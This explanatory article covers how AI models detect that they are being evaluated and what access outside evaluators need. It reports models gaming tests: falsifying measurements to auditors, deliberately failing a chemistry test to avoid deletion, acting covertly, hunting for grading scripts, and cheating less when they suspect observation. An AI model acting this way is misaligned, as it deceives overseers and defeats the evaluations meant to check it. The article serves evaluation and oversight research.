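# What access outside evaluators need when AI models can detect testing

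## What can outside evaluators see, and what does it mean for a model to detect a test?

An outside evaluation of an AI model is a test that someone other than the model's developer designs and runs, usually shortly before release. Most of the models tested this way are frontier models, the most capable large language models of their day. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build them and keep most of them closed, so customers can use them over the internet but cannot download them. Outside evaluators can examine only what the developer gives them access to, which has mostly meant sending text to the model and reading its answers. Models have become fairly good at telling these tests from ordinary use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would elsewhere.

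Governments do some of the testing through the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Independent research groups, many of them non-profits, do much of the rest. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the best known; Apollo Research tests models for deception, and SecureBio tests what they can do in biology. Commercial firms also do this work, including Gray Swan, which builds automated attacks on AI systems, and the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic hired in September 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* gives one insider's estimate that a few dozen organisations do this work worldwide.

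Some of their tests measure capabilities, for instance whether a model can break into a computer network. Others look at behavioural tendencies, meaning what a model does when it has room to choose. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes submitted falsified measurements to auditors in order to avoid regulatory violations. Still other tests go to the safeguards. Gray Swan worked with OpenAI on attacking GPT-6 Astra by prompt injection, which hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads in the course of a task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.)

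### One test, from prompt to output

A UK AISI test of four models illustrates some of what evaluators can see. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an AI research assistant would sabotage safety research. Instructions tell the model under test that it is a coding assistant inside an AI company. It then gets a task, such as writing training data to make an AI model less inclined to preserve itself. In some versions, that AI model is the assistant itself. A second model simulates everyone and everything else, writing the user's messages and making up the results when the assistant opens a file or runs a program.

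The model under test turns all this text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it has a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, in which it works through the task. It then writes its output, which may be a message, a refusal or a command to run.

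The researchers found no sabotage. But suppose the training data had come out oddly weak. An evaluator with black-box access, who can send inputs and read outputs but can't see or change the model's internals, would have little evidence of whether the model lacked the skill or held back. The reasoning trace, if the evaluator got one, might contain the reason, or a remark that the scenario looked staged.

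Grey-box access also gives the evaluator some internal quantities, such as selected activations or the probabilities of output words. The evaluator could use those probabilities to estimate how close the model came to refusing, even in a run where it complied.

White-box access lets evaluators read a model's activations, compute gradients, which measure how the output would shift if the model's internal numbers changed slightly, and fine-tune the model, which means training it further. An evaluator could train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input, to detect whether the model represents the situation as a test. The evaluator could then use steering to weaken that representation while the model runs, and check whether the model's behavior gets better or worse. The developer can offer all of these operations through a controlled interface, without handing over a copy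 of the model.

The scheme comes from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applied it to AI, for reasons that go beyond test detection. Its reasons include that nobody can try more than a small fraction of the possible inputs, and that a black-box auditor cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it.

Reasoning traces don't fit this scheme well. Customers of closed models ordinarily get only a summary of the trace or nothing at all, so an evaluator who reads the raw text, neither summarised nor filtered, has unusual access. Yet *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes this as black-box access because the model writes the text. It puts several other privileges in the same class, such as the use of checkpoints, which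 are versions of the model saved earlier in its training, and of a reduced-safeguard model, which the developer has not trained to refuse. In the UK AISI study, Souly and colleagues had the full reasoning traces of the Anthropic models but not those of GPT-5, so "black-box" covered two rather different levels of access within a single study.

Authors also draw the lines between black-box, grey-box and white-box access in different places. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box, and as white-box only if the evaluator also sets the mathematical objective, while Casper and colleagues treat all fine-tuning as white-box. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defines black-box access more narrowly, as access to outputs only, and defends it as the least that an informative audit needs. Because the labels vary, a reader who wants to know what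 an evaluator saw has to look for the list of things provided.

### Information and time

Even a complete list of that kind covers only access to the model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish this from information about the model and from the time allowed for testing, which is useful because a developer can provide a lot of one and little of another.

Access to information covers what went into the training data, how the developer will deploy the model and with what tools, what the developer's own tests found, and which safeguards are in place. Suppose a model declines to answer questions about a pathogen. Unless evaluators know the deployed model's standing instructions, they can't check whether those instructions forbid the answer, and they may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't know it. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access.

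Time is the simplest of the three and often the scarcest. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days for GPT-6 Astra and got four, according to NPR, though AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An evaluator can run existing tests in a few days, but building a new one or finding out why an old one gave a strange result takes longer. Deep access is therefore less useful when an evaluator doesn't have time to use it.

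### Recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so or acts on it. The term does not imply consciousness, and *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) explicitly rejects any "philosophically loaded" sense of it. It describes something closer to pattern recognition, since tests contain clues that give them away. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) names several clues that the company's stronger models pick up more easily: tools that return inconsistent answers, synthetic data, and obstacles that look deliberately placed to provoke a particular reaction.

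A model's awareness of a test is verbalised if the model mentions it in either its output or its reasoning trace. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its evaluators "I think you're testing me" during a clumsy test for political flattery. A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it, and evaluators cannot find this unverbalised awareness in any text they read.

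The evidence is mixed on whether a model behaves differently once it detects a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's models respond to warnings and restrictions they encounter partway through long tasks. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it what the evaluation was about did. The direction of the change depended on whether that description was correct. So a model's guess about the purpose of a test can affect its behavior more than recognizing that it is being tested.

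The evidence for the contrary case is newer and thinner. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which a line was added to the prompt of a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the figures come from a single environment. If they hold up, two successive versions of a model can differ sharply in how they act on the same information.

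OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its system card for Astra. It uses "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and reserves "oversight gaming" for cases where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the intended meaning of the test result.

### Asking the model, or reading what it writes

Evaluators can measure evaluation awareness in two basic ways without looking inside the model. In prompted measurement, the evaluator shows the model a transcript and asks whether it comes from a test or from real use. In unprompted measurement, the evaluator searches what the model wrote during an ordinary test, usually with the help of another model, and counts how often it mentioned being tested without being asked.

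*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known early prompted measurement. It used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, divided evenly between tests and real use and between plain chat and agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Nine models judged each transcript in answer to five differently worded questions. The score is how often a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. Two human reviewers did better, scoring 0.81 on chat, where the best models scored 0.71 to 0.77, and 0.996 on agentic work.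 The models also classified too many transcripts as tests.

That last habit is a reason for using this particular score, known as AUROC. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, explain the point in their follow-up to the 2025 study. They put up to five questions to a model about each transcript, count each answer as 1 for "test" or 0 for "real use", and take the average:

P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

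where K is the number of questions and each v is one answer. Merely mentioning evaluation may push every P(eval) upwards. As long as it pushes them all by about the same amount, the ranking of the transcripts stays the same, and AUROC depends only on the ranking. If the question makes ambiguous real conversations look especially suspicious, the distortion remains.

Li and colleagues also found two faults in the earlier design. The first was that Needham and colleagues chose their five questions because they worked well on one model, GPT-4.1, and a fixed set like this understates other models' ability by up to 0.08. The second was in the real-use transcripts. Every judge, regardless of which company made it, rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, so part of what looked like test detection was a reaction to the writing model's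 style.

With newer transcripts and questions chosen for each model, twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model in each of the three closed families did best in its family. The difference between 0.89 and the 0.83 of 2025 doesn't measure progress, because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on the old transcripts but 0.76 on the new ones. The rise within each family is better evidence. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research also found the ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

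How well a model identifies tests when asked and how often it mentions them unprompted are separate measurements, and they can move in opposite directions. UK AISI took both for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and the older Sonnet 4.5. When it could reason first, Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test unprompted in 17.1% of cases, against 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. But when asked directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better at telling the sabotage tests from real use.

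Li and colleagues treat a model's answer when asked directly whether it is being tested as an upper bound on its test awareness, reasoning that a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unasked. They treat verbalised awareness as a lower bound. The upper bound assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has yet checked.

Souly and colleagues also tried to find out what makes a test recognizable. They took tasks from their own staff's everyday use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and replayed them in the simulated environment. Shown a real and a simulated transcript side by side, the best model identified the simulated one only 62% of the time, and most models did worse than chance. The sabotage scenarios, run in the same environment, still looked more like tests than real use did. Much of what made them recognizable was therefore in the tasks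 themselves, which a more realistic environment will not change.

The rate at which models mention being tested without prompting needs a baseline, because models sometimes suspect a test when there is none. Infobae reports that the six models in the OpenAI study of warnings and restrictions wrote that they were under evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of comparable cases from real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes the same comparison and cautions that a model's silence about testing is not evidence that it failed to notice.

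That caution applies to most of the recent figures. Apollo Research found verbalised awareness in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. Anthropic reported a significant rise for Claude Sonnet 5 over its earlier models. OpenAI's newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may only mention them less often, and counting mentions can't show which.

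Anthropic has since published a different kind of figure for Claude Mythos 5.2, based on the model's internals as well as its text. It is the share of audit transcripts in which the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, so it combines recognition with its effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the share as 43%, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

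## Why do some evaluators say that testing outputs alone is no longer enough?

A good test result can come from a well-behaved model, or from a badly behaved one that recognised the test. Evaluators who want more than outputs start from this ambiguity. Their argument has three steps:

1. A test is evidence of good behaviour only if a badly behaved model would probably fail it.
2. A badly behaved model that recognises the test may behave well for as long as the test lasts, and pass.
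3. The outputs look alike in both cases, so an evaluator who has nothing else can't tell which one happened.

Developers' own safety arguments already depend on models being unable to hide dangerous goals from tests. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and listed the company's claims. One is that Anthropic's alignment assessment, which looks for goals that conflict with what the developer intends, found no evidence of dangerous ones. The next is that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from that assessment. If the model could hide them, the assessment's failure to find any would be very weak evidence that they are absent.

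### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers make the argument more precise. Suppose an evaluator believes, before testing, that there is a 10% chance that a model is bad, meaning that it would behave dangerously in real use. A good model passes the test 99% of the time. A bad model passes 20% of the time when it doesn't recognise the test, and 99% of the time when it does. If the bad model recognises the test in a share r of cases, its overall chance of passing is

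q = 0.2 × (1 − r) + 0.99 × r

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that a model which passed is bad:

P(bad | pass) = 0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9 × 0.99)

| How often a bad model recognises the test | Its chance of passing | Chance the model is bad after a pass | Chance the model is bad after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 2% | 90% |
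| Half the time | 60% | 6% | 82% |
| Nine times in ten | 91% | 9% | 50% |
| Always | 99% | 10% | 10% |

If the bad model never recognises the test, a pass lowers the evaluator's estimate of the chance that the model is bad from 10% to about 2%. If it recognises the test nine times in ten, a pass lowers the estimate only to 9%, so the evaluator learns almost nothing. A fail is still informative at that rate, because it raises the estimate from 10% to about 50%. Test awareness therefore mostly weakens the evidence from passes, which are the results developers cite when they release a model.

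Repeating the test may not help much, because a model that recognises it once from clues in the scenario will probably recognise it again. If a bad model recognised the test at random on half of its runs, ten passes in a row would bring the chance that the model is bad below 0.1%. But if a bad model is equally likely to recognise all ten runs or none of them, ten passes leave that chance at about 5%, barely lower than the 6% after a single pass.

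An evaluator could learn more from the same test by finding out whether the model recognised it. If good and bad models recognise the test equally often, an evaluator who knew that the model had missed the clues could use the 2% figure, while one who knew that it had spotted them would stay at 10% and look for a better test. An evaluator who can't tell which happened is left with the 6% in the table.

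### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second one two days later. According to a summary that Apollo co-wrote for the model's system card, preliminary testing found no egregious misalignment, but the model often verbalised awareness that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without "substantial further experiments". It expected those experiments to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Apollo also said in the summary that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

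UK AISI had three working days to test an early version of Opus 4.6. It found no sabotage of safety research, but cautioned that evaluation awareness complicated the validity of that finding. Opus 4.6 mentioned evaluation in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Yet when UK AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5.

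How often Opus 4.6 wrote about being tested depended heavily on whose test it was taking. Apollo stopped because of remarks the model happened to make. If it had made as few such remarks in Apollo's tests as it did in UK AISI's, Apollo would have had less warning of the same problem.

The episode is good evidence that a few days of testing can fail to produce a usable result. It is weaker evidence that evaluators need deeper access, because Apollo said that it lacked experiments and time. It did not say that it lacked the model's activations, or that having them would have settled the matter. Anthropic also thought that awareness of testing was not yet distorting the results much. The blogger thezvi agreed in *Claude Opus 4.6*, but predicted that later models would recognise more tests and mention fewer of them.

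### Anthropic's own doubts

Anthropic has since been more explicit about how test awareness affects its evidence in its August 2026 Risk Report, which assesses whether its models could cause catastrophic harm. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reports that Anthropic considers it possible that models recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. The company said this could make behavioural evaluations weaker evidence about alignment, and acknowledged that its ways of measuring awareness are imperfect. It plans to make tests more realistic while maintaining other lines of argument that do not depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models in use.

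On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic is similarly careful about case studies of misbehaviour that it found in audits. It chose the main cases from transcripts in which the model did not mention being evaluated, but warned that this is far from enough to settle whether the model would act the same way elsewhere.

Anthropic's Risk Report argues that awareness of testing only partially undermines its alignment assessments. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi replies that awareness undermines them a lot more if the model is dangerously misaligned. This objection is right because r, in the calculation above, describes a bad model, whereas researchers mostly measure awareness in models that are probably good. A model with something to hide would have more reason to look for signs of a test and act on them. A small measured effect in today's models is therefore compatible with a large r, which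 also makes the objection hard to test.

A bad model can also pass without recognising that it is being tested. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the August report. Anthropic attributes the change to uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. Writing about such incidents, it concedes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests that target the behaviours directly, including a hacking exercise with no permissible solution. These additions suggest that the earlier tests did not cover the right situations. In the calculation, poor coverage raises the 20% figure, which is the chance that a bad model passes without recognising the test. An evaluator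 with full access to the model's internals would still have to think of the missing test.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes a broader version of this complaint. Google DeepMind had written a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, which claimed that its model lacked the abilities needed for scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goals. According to the review, the company relied almost entirely on behavioural tests and never argued that such tests were sufficient. Engineers in other safety-critical fields combine testing with formal analysis, operating experience and independent assessment. On this view, behavioural tests alone would be weak evidence for such a serious claim even if models never noticed they were being tested.

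### What Apollo Research and AVERI ask for

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) gives the fullest account of what evaluators should get instead. Apollo Research wrote the policy post, published in May, with AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing AI companies. It concerns tests for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would require extreme sacrifices or be impossible.

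Apollo and AVERI ask for raw reasoning traces, the ability to fine-tune the model, and versions of it with reduced safeguards to address cases where the model states that it is being tested. Such statements are currently found mainly in the traces, which can also indicate whether a deceptive act was deliberate. Versions with reduced safeguards might reveal tendencies towards deception or power-seeking that safety training has suppressed but not removed. The post gives no separate reason for fine-tuning.

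Some evaluators ask for access to a model's activations to detect when it is aware of being tested but doesn't say so. They argue that safety training can change what a model expresses while leaving the underlying representation in place, and that the internal signal is harder to suppress through training than the visible one. They want developers to provide activations by default wherever an evaluator can reasonably suspect sandbagging or test awareness, even if the model rarely mentions testing.

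They also ask for steerable endpoints, which are connections to the model that let an evaluator apply steering during a test. They ask for these only where the developer has used steering in its own tests to make a model treat an evaluation as real use, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

Access parity extends that condition to everything else. If a developer's own evaluators relied on some form of access, outside evaluators should get functionally equivalent access, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well. But the principle sets no minimum, so a developer that never examines its model's activations would not have to give outsiders access to them. Apollo and AVERI fill this gap with a minimum list: traces, fine-tuning, versions with reduced safeguards, activations and all relevant tools.

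The post gives less detail on how to provide this access safely. Apollo and AVERI say that evaluators can have deeper access without compromising trade secrets or security. They suggest isolated testing environments, but leave the technical details to future research. Apollo also has an interest in the outcome, since it evaluates models for the companies it is asking for access. The argument's premises therefore deserve close scrutiny, though Apollo's interest is no reason to dismiss it.

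### Must evaluators assume that awareness always matters?

The strongest of those premises is that evaluators must treat awareness as "always present" and assume it materially affects the results of any black-box evaluation. In the calculation, this means setting r at or near 100%, where an evaluator learns nothing from a pass on a black-box test.

The evidence that Apollo Research offers doesn't fully support the premise as a description of current models. Its post cites an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, and others in which Anthropic steered two Claude models. In each case the models behaved somewhat worse when they were less aware of the test, which shows that awareness can matter. The post also cites two measurements of unstated awareness by Anthropic, 6.5% and 16%, which could be underestimates but are not close to "always".

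Other studies suggest that recognising a test often has little effect on a model's behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, summarises two of them. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are abilities that vary independently. This fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding that telling OpenAI's models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference.

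The distinction between recognising a test and acting on that recognition changes the numbers considerably. Suppose a bad model recognises nine tests in ten but acts on this in only a third of those cases. Awareness then gets it through 30% of tests instead of 90%, and after a pass the chance that the model is bad is about 5%. The reply is therefore a good answer to the claim of "always", but it does not establish that awareness is harmless. Thezvi's objection still applies, because the models in these studies may have had little reason to behave differently under observation.

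*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues for a more defensible version of the premise, that a model's awareness of being tested compromises the conclusions drawn from evaluations unless someone mitigates it. The mitigations it lists are more realistic test environments, less information about evaluations in training data, and suppressing the awareness itself. Only suppressing awareness clearly calls for an intervention inside the model, and only the developer can change what is in the training data.

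Apollo and AVERI's case for access holds even without the stronger version, as long as evaluators often cannot tell whether awareness affected a result. The Opus 4.6 episode supports that much. Assuming the worst may still be a sensible precaution when the possible harm is loss of control, but evaluators who do so should present it as a rule about the burden of proof, not as a finding about how models behave.

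### What varying the prompt can reveal

Another reply is that evaluators can look for test-dependent behaviour using outputs alone by adding a cue that suggests a test, as peralice did with Claude Fable 5.2. If the answers change, the cue affected them, whatever the model wrote in its reasoning.

The largest such study covered here, *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, reports 32,170 runs in three stages. The first stage added a note to the prompt saying that this was an evaluation and that safety researchers would review the response and compare it with behaviour in deployment. On one set of harmful requests, the note made Claude Opus 4.7 refuse about 34 percentage points less often and the Chinese model Qwen3-235B refuse 22 points more often. Neither model's reasoning trace contained any mention of the evaluation on the prompts used for this comparison.

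The effects shrank to between 5 and 7 points on a broader set of prompts but kept their directions in two further samples. In the third stage, the other four models, including GPT-5.5, did not respond to the note. None of the note's three claims had a reliable effect on any model when tested separately. For Opus and Qwen3, the small separate effects added up to roughly the effect of the whole note.

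Telling Opus explicitly that it was being tested made it refuse fewer harmful requests, whereas the usual worry is that a model will look safer when it recognises a test. An evaluator who assumed that awareness always makes a model look safer would have corrected this result in the wrong direction.

In the second stage, six models answered prompts that people had already labelled as resembling either evaluations or real use. The models refused the evaluation-like prompts 7.5 to 13 points more often, and the difference was statistically reliable for five of the six. Customers cannot see the reasoning of two of those five, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the comparison needed no special access. But this is the weakest part of the study, because the researcher did not assign the labels at random and acknowledges that length and formatting could explain the difference. A simpler explanation may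 be that prompts written as safety tests ask for harmful things more often than ordinary users' prompts do.

There are reasons to be cautious about the whole study. It has not been peer reviewed, and LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post under the forum's rule against text that a language model wrote or edited. The runs it describes add up to about 38,800, which doesn't match the headline figure. The researcher initially found that Qwen3's shift was tied to its statements about being evaluated, but this result did not hold up in a fresh sample.

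Varying the cues can show that a model's behaviour depends on signs of a test, but even in a flawless study, a null result can't show that it doesn't. GPT-5.5's refusal rate was exactly the same with and without the full note. Perhaps being tested doesn't affect the model's behaviour, or perhaps it already recognised the plain prompts as tests, so the note added nothing. The outputs would be identical either way. The study also poses a problem for Apollo and AVERI, because reasoning traces, the first item on their list, would not have revealed the shifts in Opus and Qwen3. The study did not examine activations.

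Changing how a model is run can also reveal problems that its ordinary answers don't show. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. When up to three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, but readings of its internal state had shifted steadily. When Kaplan switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, the answers shifted too, so the problem could then be detected from outputs alone.

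Kaplan also checked whether test recognition might explain his results. The questions that looked most like tests showed at least as much change as the others, though he doesn't rule out an effect. The result gives evaluators a reason to vary the settings before they give up on outputs. But his model was small and he changed it deliberately, so the result doesn't show that varying the settings would expose a capable model trying to pass.

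### Tests of tendencies and tests of capabilities

The effect of test awareness also depends on whether a test measures tendencies or capabilities. O'Brien notes in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model that recognises a test of tendencies may act more honest or cooperative than it would in real use. This takes no special skill, because a model that would leak a document in real use only has to refrain from leaking it during the test.

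A model can hide a capability in a test more easily than it can fake one. A model that breaks into a well-secured test network has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew the network was a test. A low score, however, is ambiguous, because the model may have been sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). O'Brien describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo in which o3, while taking a chemistry test, found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's Risk Report warns that a model might underperform to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring of it, and that people could also instruct it to do so.

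Black-box capability tests are therefore still a sound way to show that a model is dangerous, but low scores are poor evidence that it isn't. This matters because developers rely on low scores to justify lighter safeguards. The problem is more serious for tests of tendencies, which are also becoming more important. O'Brien points out that once models can do dangerous things, their tendency to do them matters as much as their ability.

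## What does access to a model's written reasoning add?

The raw reasoning trace is first on the list of what Apollo Research and AVERI want developers to provide. Evaluators can read it for signs that the model took the situation for a test. They can also edit it, let the model continue from the altered text, and see whether its behaviour changes. Editing is more informative because it can show whether mentioning a test affected what the model did, but it requires the developer to provide more than a copy of the text.

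### Reading a trace

A round of testing can produce thousands of reasoning traces, so evaluators usually have another model read them. In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a judge model sort traces by whether the model under test explicitly recognised that it was being evaluated, explicitly denied it, or did neither. After they refined the judge's instructions on 100 examples, it classified 95% of another 400 correctly.

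Measured rates of test awareness depend heavily on what counts as a mention. In one example from Fan and colleagues, QwQ-32B reasons about a racist request and writes that the user might be "testing the boundaries or trying to see if I'll comply". They treat this as recognition of a test, though the remark would apply equally well to an ordinary user testing the model's boundaries. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used a stricter judge, which was told to choose the lower category whenever it was unsure. On prompts from an honesty benchmark, this judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of the outputs of each of six open models. Rates from different judges are hard to compare, so it is useful for an evaluator with the raw traces to apply one judge to every model.

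Reading the reasoning can also reveal behavior that nobody had planned to count. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gives examples from an experimental model. The model speculated about what the dataset rewarded and often claimed to remember tasks it had seen before. It also regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it. An evaluator could have spotted the searches from the commands the model ran, but the speculation appeared only in the reasoning.

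A summary of the trace is less useful than the full trace, even for reading. A summary has to leave things out, and a passing remark about a test could easily be omitted because it contributes nothing to the task. The evaluator can't tell when this has happened. Models can be aware of a test without saying so, so counting mentions in the full trace already gives only a lower bound on awareness, and using summaries can reduce the count further. The count could also change from one model to the next because the developer changed how it writes summaries.

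### Editing a trace

A model continues from all the text so far, including its own earlier reasoning. An evaluator can therefore stop a run partway, add or delete a sentence in that reasoning, and restart the model from the edited text without changing the task or instructions.

This is an advantage over announcing a test in the prompt. Fan and colleagues tried such an announcement on eight large models. The average share of traces that recognised an evaluation rose from 4% to 50%, and the share of safe responses rose from 27% to 60%. But the announcement also told the models that evaluators were looking for a refusal rate above 95%, and that persistent failure could get a model discontinued. A model that was only doing what the prompt seemed to call for would also have refused more often.

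To edit a reasoning trace, an evaluator needs the raw text and a way to make the model continue from the edited version. A summary isn't enough, because replacing the original reasoning with it changes far more than the sentence of interest. An evaluator who can read the raw trace but not edit it can only compare runs that mention a test with runs that don't. Any difference in behavior may come from whatever prompted the mention. For instance, a clumsy scenario might make a model suspicious and also give it less reason to misbehave.

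Apollo Research points out that standard black-box access doesn't let evaluators edit a model's reasoning trace, though Charnock and colleagues class reading the trace as black-box access. Most of the experiments below use open models because anyone can edit their reasoning.

Editing a model's reasoning would reveal little if the reasoning only commented on a decision the model had already made. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this possibility with three open models and 50 questions. The researchers inserted hints into the models' reasoning and checked whether an expected element dropped out of the answers, collecting 45,000 answers with and without hints. They concluded that the reasoning does influence the answers, but that the models don't report the influence. These results don't settle whether a sentence about being tested would have the same influence.

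### The o3 experiment

Apollo Research and OpenAI examined that question in 2025, as part of a project on training models not to scheme. They measured how often OpenAI's o3 took covert actions, in which a model hides or misrepresents what it is doing. One task was the chemistry test that o3 deliberately failed. Other tasks seem to have made a model choose between reporting honestly and misreporting, judging by remarks Hobbhahn quotes from the traces.

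In runs where o3 had reasoned about being evaluated, it acted covertly 13.2% of the time. When the researchers removed that reasoning and let the model continue, the rate rose to 24.2%. In runs where o3 had not mentioned an evaluation, it acted covertly 24.5% of the time. When the researchers inserted reasoning about being evaluated that o3 had written in another transcript, the rate fell to 18.6%.

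The two baselines differ because they describe different runs. An evaluator who could only read the traces would have seen the rates of 13.2% and 24.5% but could not have known whether the mentions explained the gap. The edits suggest that the mentions explain much of it. Removing them closed nearly all of the 11.3-point gap, and inserting them closed about half. These fractions are rough because the two groups may have contained different scenarios, but both edits moved the rate in the direction that people worried about test awareness would expect.

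Hobbhahn says his team doesn't fully know why the effect was only partial. One of his guesses is that several considerations influenced o3's behavior, and the test was only one of them. Another is that deleting the visible statements left some unstated awareness of the test in place, in which case the experiment understates the effect of awareness. The inserted passages may also have fitted their new tasks poorly, which would explain why insertion had less effect than removal.

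Test awareness made o3 look better than it was, but it didn't hide the problem. An evaluator who took the 13.2% at face value would have underestimated, by almost half, how often o3 acted covertly when it didn't reason about being tested. They would still have found covert action in about one run in eight. o3 was far from the bad model in the earlier calculation, which always passes when it recognises a test.

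The same project found that stated awareness can rise quickly during training. In one training run of a model larger than o3, the share of traces showing it rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one. Hobbhahn thinks this rise came from reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In o3, by contrast, some of the project's own alignment training at least doubled stated awareness. Models may therefore acquire the habit in more than one way.

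Heidari and colleagues found a smaller rise in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints. Their judge flagged at least a weak sign of test awareness in 0.9% of outputs from the 32-billion-parameter base model and in 6.1% of outputs after the model's final training for reasoning. An evaluator with both checkpoints and reasoning traces can find the training stage at which a model began to mention tests.

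### Studies that found smaller and larger effects

Knecht and colleagues' 2026 resampling study is the best evidence against a large general effect. It covered eight open reasoning models and four sets of 500 questions about harmful requests, scenarios in which misbehaviour would be useful to the model, moral dilemmas and political opinions.

To remove a mention of testing, the researchers cut the trace just before it and had the model write the rest again, up to 20 times, until they got a version without one. To insert a mention, they added a stock sentence about evaluation to a trace that had none. Any tampering with a trace might change the answer, so they also ran controls. They added a sentence of reflection unrelated to evaluation to some traces, and cut others after the mention instead of before it.

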